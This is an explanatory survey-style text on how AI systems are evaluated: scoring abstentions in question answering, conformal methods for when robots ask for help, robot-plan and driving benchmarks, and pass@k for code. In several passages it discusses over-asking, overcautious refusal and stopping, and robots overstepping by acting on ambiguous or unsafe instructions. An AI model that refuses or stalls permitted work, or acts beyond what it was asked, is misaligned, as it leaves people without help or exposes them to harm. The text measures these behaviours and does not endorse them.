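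For a fairer test, a mitigation method that makes a model decline questions should be compared with the original model after withholding the same number of its least confident answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. With the method, it declines 40 and gets 51 of the other 60 right, so its accuracy on answered questions rises from 60% to 85%. If the original model also has 51 right answers among the 60 left after withholding its 40 least confident, the method does no better than a simple confidence cut-off.

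The curve also connects to the penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, uses an equivalent scale on which a correct answer earns 1, a refusal earns *t* and a wrong answer earns 0. On that scale:

**gain over declining everything = coverage × (accuracy on answered questions − t)**

At t = 0.75, model A from the earlier example gains 0.96 × (0.9375 − 0.75) = 0.18 points per question, and model B gains 0.01.

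### Objections to a fixed penalty

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use, because inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than inventing an elevator's weight limit. Researchers' choices vary accordingly. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a penalty of 4, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 80%, while *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) includes a penalty of 100, which corresponds to about 99%.

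Kalai and colleagues reply that the exact value matters less if the test states it. They call such tests "open rubric" and recommend running them at several thresholds. A model that follows the stated rule can do well at every threshold. If the rule is hidden, the scores depend partly on whether the model's usual caution happens to match the tester's penalty.

An experiment on SimpleQA tested a mitigation method on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without a stated rule for penalizing wrong answers. In this method, a model answers twice, checks whether its answers agree, and declines if they don't. Without a stated rule, the method reduced both errors and accuracy on all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated rule, it improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero, where the method was changed to choose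 the better of the two answers instead of declining. Without the method, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9.

Testers may still have good reason to hide the scoring rule from the system. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* does so deliberately, to measure how products behave when ordinary users ask questions without stating a penalty for wrong answers. Such a score is useful to a buyer who weighs wrong answers against refusals much as the tester does.

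A more practical objection is that models may not follow the rule. Moon tested 12 versions of open models with three to eight billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line to the prompt that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, the threshold hardly mattered, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points. Larger models may do better, since the four that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose.

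A high abstention rate is therefore not evidence that a model applies the threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates the threshold a model actually uses by fitting a curve to its refusals and finding the confidence at which the model is equally likely to answer or decline.

Developers can instead enforce the threshold outside the model, by withholding any answer whose estimated probability of being correct falls below it. Raising the threshold then cannot increase coverage. But the estimates may not transfer to new questions. When Moon calibrated them on TriviaQA and applied them to the PopQA dataset, the result at a threshold of 0.75 was worse than with the "I abstain" line.

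Penalties also magnify grading errors, so high penalties require unusually accurate labels. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 95 right, but the grader marks three of the right answers wrong. Accuracy falls from 95% to 92%, while a score that deducts 9 points per wrong answer falls from 50 to 20.

Finally, grading every answer as "correct", "wrong" or "I don't know" is crude. A model unsure of a birthday could say "sometime in autumn", which is less useful than the exact date but better than a false one. Kalai and colleagues accept that the three grades form a "false trichotomy", but argue that, unlike grading answers only as right or wrong, they at least allow for "I don't know".

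## Robot planning: success rates when the robot may ask for help

Suppose a person tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The instruction is ambiguous, and the metal bowl could damage the microwave or start a fire. A language model that plans the robot's actions may still confidently choose one. The robot can instead ask which bowl the person means, just as a chatbot can decline to answer a question. Asking prevents mistakes, but a robot that asks about everything doesn't save people any work.

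*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a mitigation method that decides when a robot should ask for help. The user chooses a target success rate, such as 85%, and KnowNo offers a statistical guarantee of reaching it. The guarantee relies on *conformal prediction*, a general technique that uses a model's confidence scores to build a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability.

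### How KnowNo decides when to ask

KnowNo turns planning into a multiple-choice question:

1. The language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, and writes four possible next actions. KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model picks an option by its letter. The probability it gives to each letter is its confidence in that option.
3. Before the robot goes into use, researchers collect a *calibration set* of scenarios like those it will face, and label the right option in each. Every scenario gets a score of one minus the model's confidence in the right option, so a high score means that the model thought the right action unlikely.
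4. They sort the N scores from low to high and take the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the failure rate that the user accepts. This score is the quantile, q̂.
5. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that passes the resulting threshold:

**prediction set = all options with confidence ≥ 1 − q̂**

6. If exactly one action is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose. The person supplies the action if the right choice is "not listed here", and stops the robot if the right choice is missing from the set.

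Suppose there are nine calibration scenarios and the target success rate is 80%. The model's confidence in the right option was 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. Each score is one minus the confidence, so the scores run from 0.05 to 0.90. The cutoff is the eighth-lowest score, because (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. That score is 0.70, so the robot keeps options with a confidence of at least 0.30. For the microwave instruction, the model gives 0.48 to the plastic bowl, 0.35 to the metal bowl, and 0.12, 0.03 and 0.02 to the rest. Two options remain, so the robot asks for help. With a target of 90%, the confidence threshold would drop to 0.10 and the question would include a third option.

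The method works even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the other nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the set contains the right option.

An unlucky calibration set can still produce a poor threshold. Ren and colleagues used 400 scenarios and a stricter setting so that 99% of calibration sets would give a threshold that meets the target. For a target success rate of 85%, this means aiming for an average of about 89%. For tasks with several steps, they scored each calibration task by the lowest confidence the model gave to a correct step, so the guarantee applies to the whole task.

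### Four metrics

| Metric | What it measures | Characteristic |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of scenarios in which the set contains the right action | Compliance |
| Success rate | Share of scenarios in which the robot does the right thing, with help if it asks | Compliance |
| Help rate | Share of scenarios, or of steps, in which the robot asks | Desirability |
| Set size | Average number of options in the set | Desirability |

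Chakraborty and colleagues list success, coverage and the rate of clarifying questions (the help rate) under desirability. In the table, doing what the person meant is instead a hard constraint, because asking more often improves success and coverage but worsens the help rate.

Ren and colleagues report two success rates. *Plan success* means the robot settled on the right action, and *task success* means it also carried out that action. If the person the robot asks for help always answers correctly, plan success equals coverage.

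### Results

In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls according to vague instructions, with 200 trials for each kind of vagueness. Overall, KnowNo came closer to the 85% target success rate than five other methods. It asked for help 18% of the time when object names were vague, 69% when positions were vague ("next to the green bowl") and 79% when numbers were vague ("a few blocks").

The hardware tests compared KnowNo with Simple Set, which adds options in order of confidence until their total confidence reaches a chosen level. In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food by a person's tastes, with information about only some of those tastes. In the other, a mobile robot fetched, stored and threw away things in an office kitchen.

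| Test | Method | Plan success | Task success | Set size | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 1.72 | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 2.04 | 72% of steps, 100% of trials |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | – | 0% |
| Kitchen, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 2.22 | 67% |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 2.38 | 81% |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | – | 0% |

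Ren and colleagues tuned Simple Set to match KnowNo's plan success, so their help rates can be compared directly. KnowNo asked for help less often in both tests, but it still asked in 46 of the 50 sorting trials.

A weak planner can still have a high success rate if it asks for help often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their language model, PaLM-2L, with GPT-3.5, plan success on the kitchen tasks stayed at 87%. But GPT-3.5 tended to favour the options labelled D and E, whatever they were, and the help rate rose from 67% to 86%. Changing the confidence score had a similar effect. When they scored each option by the perplexity of its wording instead of the probability of its letter, the robot asked for help in every scenario with a vague number.

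### Does the robot ask at the right moments?

If the person answers correctly, a robot that always asks for help and shows all five options would have a plan success of 100%, even if its language model were useless.

Asking for help at random would also produce a high success rate. In the kitchen, the robot chose correctly 62% of the time without help. If it had asked about a random 67% of the tasks and shown all five options each time, its plan success would have been 0.67 + 0.33 × 0.62 = 87%, the same as KnowNo's. KnowNo's sets averaged 2.2 options, compared with 3.7 for random asking, which makes its questions easier to answer. But shortening the list sometimes removes the right option, and these figures do not show that KnowNo was better than chance at choosing when to ask. Ren and colleagues did not include random asking as a baseline.

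*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) did include it. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. The paper's method, R2-VLA, adds a small network that estimates how far each proposed movement is from what an expert would do. If the estimate is too high, an expert chooses the movement instead. In these tests, the expert was another trained policy. The table shows averages over four sets of simulated tasks for the model π0-FAST.

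| When the expert steps in | Success rate | Share of decisions by the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 62.8% | 0% |
| At random | 65.5% | 49.0% |
| When the scene looks unlike stored demonstrations | 68.1% | 59.6% |
| When the model's action probabilities are spread out | 70.2% | 59.1% |
| When R2-VLA's estimate is high | 72.0% | 49.0% |

At the same help rate, R2-VLA succeeded 6.5 percentage points more often than asking at random times, so most of the gain comes from when it asks. On one set of tasks, asking at random times lowered the success rate from 72.0% to 70.8%.

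R2-VLA met its target success rate in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task set, but the targets were modest. On the longest tasks, π0-FAST succeeded 42.7% of the time against a target of 40%, even though the expert made 66.3% of its decisions.

### When a lower help rate is worse

A good robot should ask about ambiguous instructions. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, a person says "Put the soda in the drawer" when there are two sodas and two drawers. KnowNo's set contained only one option, putting the Coke in the top drawer. The person happened to want that, so the guess counted as a success and also lowered the help rate.

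Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, proposed metrics that separate needed questions from needless ones:

- **Overask rate** = clear instructions about which the robot asks / all clear instructions
- **Overstep rate** = wrong or overconfident choices made without asking / all choices made without asking
- **Exact set rate** = sets that contain all the valid options and nothing else / all sets

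They also proposed a planner that looks up worked examples of reasoning about ambiguity before it chooses. The table compares it with KnowNo on 200 household tasks, many of which involve safety. Both used GPT-3.5 and conformal prediction with a target of 85%.

| | KnowNo | Introspective planning |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 84.5% | 85.0% |
| Help rate | 94.0% | 71.5% |
| Overask rate | 88.5% | 9.0% |
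| Overstep rate | 27.3% | 26.3% |
| Exact set rate | 10.0% | 51.0% |

The new planner and KnowNo succeeded at almost the same rate, but the new planner asked far fewer needless questions. When it acted without asking, it was wrong or overconfident about as often as KnowNo.

Neither the success rate nor the help rate measures whether the options a robot offers are relevant. For example, a robot asked for a soda might offer an apple as well as a Coke and a Sprite. In this test, 83.5% of KnowNo's sets of options contained one that did not fit the instruction.

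*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) tested the same ability with 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks. The tasks in each pair are nearly identical, but only one is ambiguous. For example, one asks for coffee in "a ceramic mug" and the other for coffee in "a mug" when there are several. A robot should ask about preferences like this, but not about common sense, such as whether to wash vegetables before making a salad. KnowNo and two other conformal methods mostly either always asked for help or never did, whether or not the task was ambiguous. On KnowNo's own, simpler tasks, Ivanova and colleagues measured a success rate of 79% and a help rate of 80%, which they consider consistent with the original results. The language models they tested are now old, so newer ones might be better at telling the ambiguous tasks from the unambiguous ones.

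### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to the average success rate over situations like those in the calibration set, not to any particular situation. Suppose that 80% of instructions are clear and the robot succeeds on 95% of them, but it succeeds on only 45% of the ambiguous ones. Its average success rate is 85%, so it would meet an 85% target despite failing on most ambiguous instructions.

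The guarantee also does not apply separately to the cases in which the robot acts alone. With GPT-4, KnowNo had a success rate of 84.5% on Liang and colleagues' safety tasks, but many of those successes came from the person's answers, and its overstep rate was 35.3%.

A robot calibrated in one kitchen has no guaranteed success rate in another with different objects or users. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), which describes a system that translates instructions into logical formulas, states that its guarantee fails under such a shift. The drop in success rate may be small in practice. When Liang and colleagues tried KnowNo on 100 new scenes and instructions, its success rate was 80% with GPT-3.5 and 85% with GPT-4, against a target of 85%. With only 100 tests, the shortfall for GPT-3.5 could be due to chance.

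The robot must also perceive the scene correctly. In the sorting test, the object detector often confused dark items such as the toy peanut butter and the meat patty, so Ren and colleagues did not put such items together in a scene. The guarantee therefore covers only scenes without these combinations.

The model may fail to list the right action. KnowNo's fifth option lets the person supply it, and the scenario then counts as a success even though the model proposed nothing useful. Without such an option, no threshold could put the right action in the set.

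Ren and colleagues assume the person always answers correctly. If the person answered 10% of KnowNo's kitchen questions wrongly, plan success could fall from 87% to about 80%, below the target. The success rate of a robot that always asks would drop by even more, because every task would depend on the person. Some wrong answers would also be dangerous. On tasks chosen for their safety risks, Liang and colleagues found that 64% of KnowNo's option sets with GPT-4 contained a potentially unsafe option.

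KnowNo's guarantee covers the choice of action and assumes that the robot can carry it out. In the kitchen, about 86% of the movements worked, so task success was only 76% even though plan success was 87%. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends the approach to teams of robots but keeps this assumption.

### Repairs in newer systems

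R2-VLA extends the guarantee to the robot's movements by calibrating on whole tasks. Liu and colleagues run the robot on the calibration tasks with each candidate threshold and count the failures. They then calculate the probability of so few failures if the true failure rate were exactly at the accepted limit. For example, if the limit is 20% and the robot fails 10 of 100 tasks, the probability of 10 or fewer failures is about 0.6%, which is good evidence that the true rate is below the limit. Because they test many thresholds, they require stronger evidence for each one. They choose the passing threshold with the lowest help rate.

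R2-VLA also stores the expert's corrections and retrieves them later. This changes how the robot behaves, so the guarantee no longer holds for the old threshold, and Liu and colleagues recalibrate it on new tasks after each update. Over several rounds, the success rate rose and the help rate fell.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses the case in which the robot cannot do the task. The system samples ten possible movement sequences, predicts the outcome of each and has a vision-language model describe the outcomes. Conformal prediction then selects from these descriptions and a "none of the above" option. If one outcome remains, the robot acts. If several options remain, it asks what the person wants. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take over the controls and later learns from the correction.

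Steering a robot arm takes skill and far more effort than answering a question, which takes seconds. But Yuan and colleagues count a question as a single step of human control. By that measure, people controlled 6% of the steps when the robot moved a cup, compared with 10% when a person watched and intervened at will, and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several copies of its control policy disagreed. The comparison does not hold success rates constant, so it does not show how much help each method needs to reach the same success rate.

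Yuan and colleagues report coverage, the rate of clarifying questions and set size separately for clear, ambiguous and impossible tasks. This makes the rate of clarifying questions much easier to interpret, because it should be high for ambiguous tasks and low for clear ones. Some versions that had the model reason step by step asked questions on nearly every task. In the best version, clarifying questions raised success on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points, but that is only three more successes in 20 trials.

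Another approach is to train the language model so that the robot needs less help. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) adds a penalty during training whenever the set contains both the right action and a wrong one. It adds no such penalty when the right action is missing, so the model first learns to include the right action and then to exclude wrong ones. Wang and colleagues report lower help rates than with other training methods at the same coverage target.

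A robot needs reliable confidence estimates to decide whether to act or wait, and training a model only to choose better actions may not provide them. *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation of Vision-Language Model-Based Early Action Anticipation for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) tested models that predict what a person is about to do from the first moments of an action. Better ranking of the possible actions did not necessarily come with more reliable confidence.

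## Robot plans and driving: feasibility, rule checks and task success

With KnowNo, a robot chooses each step from a few options, one of which is right. When a model writes a whole plan in advance, many plans can be right, so researchers usually run the plan and check what happens.

*Deploying and Evaluating LLMs to Program Service Mobile Robots* (Hu, Lucchetti and colleagues, 2023) introduces RoboEval, a benchmark that checks what the robot did and in what order, as well as the final result. These extra checks matter because a program might get the right result by luck. For example, if someone asks a robot how many conference rooms have no markers, the program might correctly answer "two" without checking any rooms.

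### How RoboEval checks a program

1. A language model receives an instruction, a list of eight robot skills (such as going to a room, asking a question and picking up an object) and a few example programs. It then writes a short Python program that uses those skills.
2. A simulator runs the program in several versions of a building, which differ in where people and objects are and how people answer questions. It has no physics, only lists of rooms, objects and people. It records each action in order.
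3. A checker compares each record with rules written for that version of the building.

The rules use *temporal logic*, which adds terms such as "eventually" and "always" to ordinary logic. In one task, the robot must go to Alice's office, ask whether she would like lunch, and tell her to come to the lobby if she says yes. With F for "eventually", G for "always from then on", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", a simplified version of the rules is:

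- **If Alice says yes:** F(office ∧ F(ask ∧ F(invite)))
- **If Alice says no:** F(office ∧ F(ask ∧ G(¬invite)))

The first rule requires the robot to reach the office at some point, later ask Alice, and after that invite her. A program that invites Alice regardless of her answer passes the first rule but breaks the second.

### Scores and causes of failure

RoboEval has 16 tasks, each worded in five ways, for 80 instructions in total. Hu and colleagues had five models write 50 programs for each instruction and computed pass@1, the chance that a single program is correct. GPT-4 wrote at least one correct program for 79 of the 80 instructions. StarCoder, an open model trained on code, wrote no correct programs for 39 instructions. On the easiest tasks, at least four of the five models scored above 0.7, while on the hardest, at least three scored below 0.2.

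Replacing "ask" with "inquire" in a task also seemed to make some models less likely to use the robot's "ask" skill, so a test with only one wording per task could give a misleading score.

The models are long out of date, but their failures still illustrate what a success rate combines:

- **Python errors:** The program crashes or gets stuck in a loop. GPT-4's most common error of this kind was using a variable that it had never defined.
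- **Infeasible actions:** The program runs but tells the robot to do something impossible, such as putting down an object when it is not holding one. Invented places and objects made up 34% of these errors for GPT-3.5, 68% for PaLM 2, 73% for CodeLlama and 81% for StarCoder.
- **Broken task rules:** Every action is possible, but the robot does the wrong thing, or does it in the wrong place or order. Most of these errors involved speaking in the wrong place or getting the first or last action wrong.

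Many failures came from the phrase "Come back and tell me", which requires the program to save the robot's starting location before the robot leaves. Programs that did not save it left the robot with no location to return to, and some made one up, such as a kitchen that the instruction never mentioned. The same mistake could therefore count as an infeasible action in one program and a broken rule in another. Instructions that named the destination, such as "return to the mail room", did not cause this problem.

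A low score can also suggest the wrong weakness. Four of the hard tasks seemed to test common sense, such as by having the robot count how many people chose a savory snack. When Hu and colleagues kept only the common-sense checks, most scores on these tasks rose, so the models had often failed for other reasons, such as not returning to the start.

They also tested a simple mitigation method. Before a program reaches the robot, the simulator runs it in five randomly varied buildings. If the program crashes or attempts something impossible, the model writes a new one. This increased the share of correct programs for all five models, although three of them never produced a working program for some tasks.

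The filter does not check the task rules, which people have to write separately for each task. A program that only outputs "Done" would always pass. Because the method selects programs that run, the share of programs that run is a poor measure of its success.

### What one success rate combines

Suppose someone in the living room tells a robot, "Take the mug from the bedroom to the kitchen, then come back and tell me. Stay out of the nursery." The robot fetches the mug, takes a shortcut through the nursery, leaves the mug in the kitchen, turns on the radio, and comes back to report.

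| Question | Result | Characteristic |
|---|---|---|
| Does the program run? | Yes | Compliance |
| Can the robot perform every action? | Yes | Compliance |
| Does the robot follow the rules? | No, it enters the nursery | Compliance |
| Does it reach the goal? | Yes | Compliance, or desirability in the survey's table |
| Does it take a short route? | Yes | Desirability |
| Does every step serve the task? | No, the radio does not | Relevance |

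This plan counts as a success if the success rate is based on where the mug ends up and whether the robot reports back, but as a failure if the robot must follow every rule. It scores well on efficiency only because it breaks a rule.

The violation rate also depends on the denominator, because a program that crashes at the start cannot enter the nursery. Suppose 40 of 100 programs crash and 12 of the other 60 break the nursery rule. The violation rate is 12% of all programs but 20% of those that run. If a better model writes 100 programs that all run, and 18 break the rule, the rate among all programs rises from 12% to 18%, while the rate among those that run falls from 20% to 18%.

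Few metrics measure the relevance or plausibility of plans. The only relevance metric that Chakraborty and colleagues list is the probability that the model assigns to an action, which is weak evidence because a model can assign high probability to a pointless step. Their own criterion is that a plan should not add steps that stray from the goal. Rules can partly test this. For example, RoboEval counts a visit to an irrelevant location as an error.

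The survey's criterion for plausibility is whether a plan is reasonable and seems to attempt the goal, but one of its two metrics, "non-compliance rate", sounds more like a measure of compliance.

### Instructions that do not fit the scene

RoboEval's models sometimes invented objects without any prompting. Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *HEAL*, a different team from the survey's, tried to provoke such errors. They gave 12 models a household task and a written list of the objects in a simulated room, and asked for the goals that a robot should achieve, such as "the book is on the shelf". They changed existing tasks in four ways to create 2,574 prompts:

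- **Distractor:** The instruction mentions an extra object that is not in the room.
- **Missing object:** The list leaves out an object that the task needs.
- **Synonym:** The list uses another name for an object, such as "pail" for "bucket".
- **Wrong room:** The list comes from an unrelated scene with none of the needed objects.

The main metric is CHAIR's per-object rate, the share of objects named in the output that are not on the list. The table shows this rate for five models in VirtualHome, the harder of two simulated environments. The last column shows how often the model correctly declined or left the plan empty, counting only wrong-room outputs without hallucinations.

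| Model | Original | Distractor | Missing object | Synonym | Wrong room | Declined, wrong room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 73.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1% | 2.2% | 16.6% | 31.0% | 14.4% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 0.6% | 22.4% | 5.7% | 36.0% | 43.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.5% | 12.8% | 22.8% | 8.0% | 37.6% | 19.0% |
| Mistral Large | 1.6% | 14.0% | 21.1% | 15.2% | 47.1% | 17.3% |

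The last column shows that a plan without invented objects can still be wrong. When asked to turn on a washing machine that was not there, one model planned to turn on the shower instead. The shower was on the list, so the plan had a perfect CHAIR score. Gemini 2.0 Flash invented the fewest objects, but among the cases where it should have declined and did not hallucinate, it still made a plan in about a quarter.

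Some of the counted hallucinations are also fairly harmless. Writing "bucket" when the list says "pail" could stop a program that needs exact names, but the word still refers to an object on the list. In one distractor example, the instruction included not bumping into a printer that was not there, and the model added the goal of not touching it.

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on photographs. It introduces RoboAbstention, a set of 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out, based on 1,250 images from five robotics datasets. Some instructions name an object that is not in the image, such as a rubber duck. Others are ambiguous, contradictory or physically impossible, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described each image, fixed rules selected suitable objects from the description, and templates turned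 these into instructions. An instruction could therefore have the wrong label if Claude overlooked an object.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on 39.0% of the instructions, counting requests for clarification as abstentions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, which Google designed for robots, abstained on 16.5%, but better prompting raised this to 93.6%. But a robot that refused everything would score 100%, so judging the improvement also requires instructions that the robot should follow, such as AmbiK's unambiguous tasks.

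### When every output is valid

A metric can reach its best value long before the system is good. *A Language Agent for Autonomous Driving* (Mao, Ye and colleagues, 2023) presented Agent-Driver, which uses GPT-3.5 to plan a car's path for the next three seconds as six pairs of coordinates. An output counted as invalid if any coordinate was not a number. After training on 23 examples, the system produced two invalid outputs in 6,019 test scenes. With about 230 or more, it produced none.

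The survey by Chakraborty and colleagues attributes the zero to Agent-Driver's self-correction step, but the experiment varied only the amount of training data. The step has a different purpose, which is to check whether the path would hit something and, if so, shift it. In a separate test, self-correction lowered the average collision rate from 0.35% to 0.23%.

By this definition, six numbers are valid even if they describe a path into a wall. The metric is a useful basic check, because a car cannot follow a path that contains words, but it cannot measure further improvement once the count reaches zero. Going from 10% to 100% of the training data left the count at zero, while the planned paths came closer to those of human drivers (the average distance fell from 0.80 m to 0.74 m) and the collision rate fell slightly, from 0.23% to 0.21%.

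### Distance from the human path and collision rate

These two driving metrics usually come from *open-loop* tests, in which a model plans a path from recorded sensor data but no car follows it. A common source is nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 scenes recorded mainly in Boston and Singapore. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) describes how both metrics work:

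- **L2 error** is the distance between each planned point (x, y) and the point (x̂, ŷ) where the human driver was at the same moment: √((x − x̂)² + (y − ŷ)²).
- **Collision rate** measures how often a box the size of the car, placed at each planned point, overlaps with the recorded position of another road user.

L2 error treats all deviations of the same size alike. A car one metre behind the human driver's position and a car one metre to the side, where a cyclist is riding, both have an error of one metre. A sensible path can also have a large error, for example if the human driver overtook a truck and the model waits behind it.

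L2 error and collision rate vary considerably with how they are calculated. One version reports the values at exactly one, two and three seconds, and counts collisions only with vehicles. Another averages the values over all points up to each of those times, and also counts collisions with pedestrians. Mao and colleagues report an L2 error of 0.74 m and a collision rate of 0.21% for Agent-Driver under the first version, but 0.37 m and 0.09% under the second.

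A planner can do well on both metrics without camera images of the road. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a small network called Ego-MLP that received only the car's motion and a driving command, such as "turn left". They compared it with versions of two leading camera-based systems, UniAD and VAD, whose planners also received the car's motion. They also added a third metric, how often the planned path hits the edge of the road.

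| Planner | L2 error | Collision rate | Road-edge collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going straight at the same speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP (no cameras) | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |

Ego-MLP does well on the first two metrics partly because 73.9% of the nuScenes data consists of driving straight ahead. It leaves the road more often than the camera systems, as the third metric shows. Replacing VAD's camera images with blank ones left it unable to detect objects but hardly changed its planning scores. A planner without camera input is a useful baseline for detecting a weak test, as answer length is in question answering.

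Agent-Driver benefited from information about its surroundings. With a tenth of the training data, a version given only the car's own motion had a collision rate of 0.32%, compared with 0.23% for the full system.

### From replayed traffic to closed-loop driving

In a *closed-loop* test, the simulated car follows the plan, and what it sees next depends on where it went. Small errors can therefore build up, and other road users can react. Closed-loop tests often use a driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each offence. In Bench2Drive, a widely used benchmark, the penalty is 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that completes the route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42.

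Agent-Driver had a lower collision rate than VAD on nuScenes (0.09% against 0.14%), but this advantage only partly carried over to closed-loop driving. On ten simulated routes, Agent-Driver completed more of the distance (91.4% against 87.3%) but had a lower driving score (57.3 against 64.3), which implies heavier penalties for infractions.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results for several planners in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*. If L2 error predicted good driving, its rank correlation with driving score would be close to −1, because planners with lower errors would score higher. They report −0.36 for seven planners, although the figures in their table give −0.14. Both correlations are too weak to be useful, and seven planners are too few for a precise estimate.

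A newer open-loop benchmark, NAVSIM, did much better. Its score for eight planners had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score on Bench2Drive. The formula treats hard and soft constraints differently:

**NAVSIM score = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) / 12**

NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable area. The formula multiplies by both, so a serious violation of either can reduce the score to zero, which suits a compliance metric. The other factor is a weighted average of the safety margin before a possible collision (TTC), comfort (C) and progress along the route (EP), which are closer to measures of desirability. EP had a correlation of 0.83 with the driving score, while NC had only 0.45, partly because all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on NC.

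SafeDrive, the planner with the best collision score, ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive caution, but their data do not fit this explanation well. SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than two of the planners that ranked below it there but above it on Bench2Drive, and the version of Bench2Drive used in the comparison reports slow driving separately instead of including it in the driving score.

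A collision rate can make an overly cautious driving system look better than it is, because a car that stops can avoid a collision without completing its route. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a safety system that overrides a driving model's risky manoeuvres. The system almost eliminated collisions with pedestrians and animals and raised the overall success rate, but some of the avoided collisions ended with the car stopped and unable to continue, and these would count as full successes if collision rate were the only metric.

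### What simulation leaves untested

Tests called "closed-loop" vary widely in realism. According to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), the first version of NAVSIM lets the model plan only once, while other vehicles follow their recorded paths. The second version adds a follow-up stage with synthetic images that depend on the first plan. Bench2Drive is fully closed-loop but runs in a simulator built on a game engine, while AlpaSim generates photorealistic camera images.

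A driving agent can improve greatly in a closed-loop test that leaves out much of the driving task. *Jev with Foresight* (2026) presents an agent that predicts the result of each possible action before choosing one. In a simulated motorway merge, this lowered its collision rate from 26.0% to 2.4%. But the agent received the exact positions of the other vehicles, chose among only five actions, and left the steering and braking to the simulator. So the test did not measure whether the agent could recognise a vehicle in heavy rain or brake smoothly on a wet road.

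The test also included a simple baseline that assumed every other vehicle would keep its current speed. This lowered the collision rate to 2.8%, nearly as much as the language-based predictions did. On recorded real traffic, the baseline did better than the language-based predictions, with a collision rate of 1.8% against 2.8%. Predicting what other vehicles will do clearly helped, but these results give little evidence that it requires a language model.

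The household tests have similar gaps. RoboEval's simulator can detect that a robot tried to pick up two objects at once, but not that a mug slipped from its gripper. The programs also cannot adapt to unexpected changes while they run, so a program that passed every rule could still fail if a corridor were blocked. *HEAL* gives most models a correct written list of the objects in the room, whereas a real robot has to recognise them first. In a small test with three vision-language models, replacing the list with an image made them include the distractor more often. Gemma 3's rate, for example, rose from 33.0% to 36.7%. Providing both the list and the image lowered it to 24.1%.

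## Code generation: tests passed and kinds of error

Checking RoboEval's robot programs required a simulated building. Most other programs can run directly on a computer, so researchers usually test generated code by running it on sample inputs and comparing the outputs with the expected ones.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) helped make running tests the standard way to evaluate generated code. It introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short, hand-written Python problems. Each problem gives a function's name, its inputs and a description of what it should do. The model writes the function, which counts as correct if it passes all the problem's tests, 7.7 on average.

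### One answer or the best of several

The usual metric is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* programs for a problem passes the tests. To estimate it, researchers have the model write *n* programs, count the *c* that pass, and compute:

**pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)**

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, so the fraction is the chance that *k* programs drawn from the *n* are all wrong. The final score is the average over all problems.

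Suppose a model writes n = 10 programs and c = 3 are correct. Then pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 30%, and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252 = 91.7%. The simpler estimate 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ gives 83.2% for pass@5 and is too low on average.

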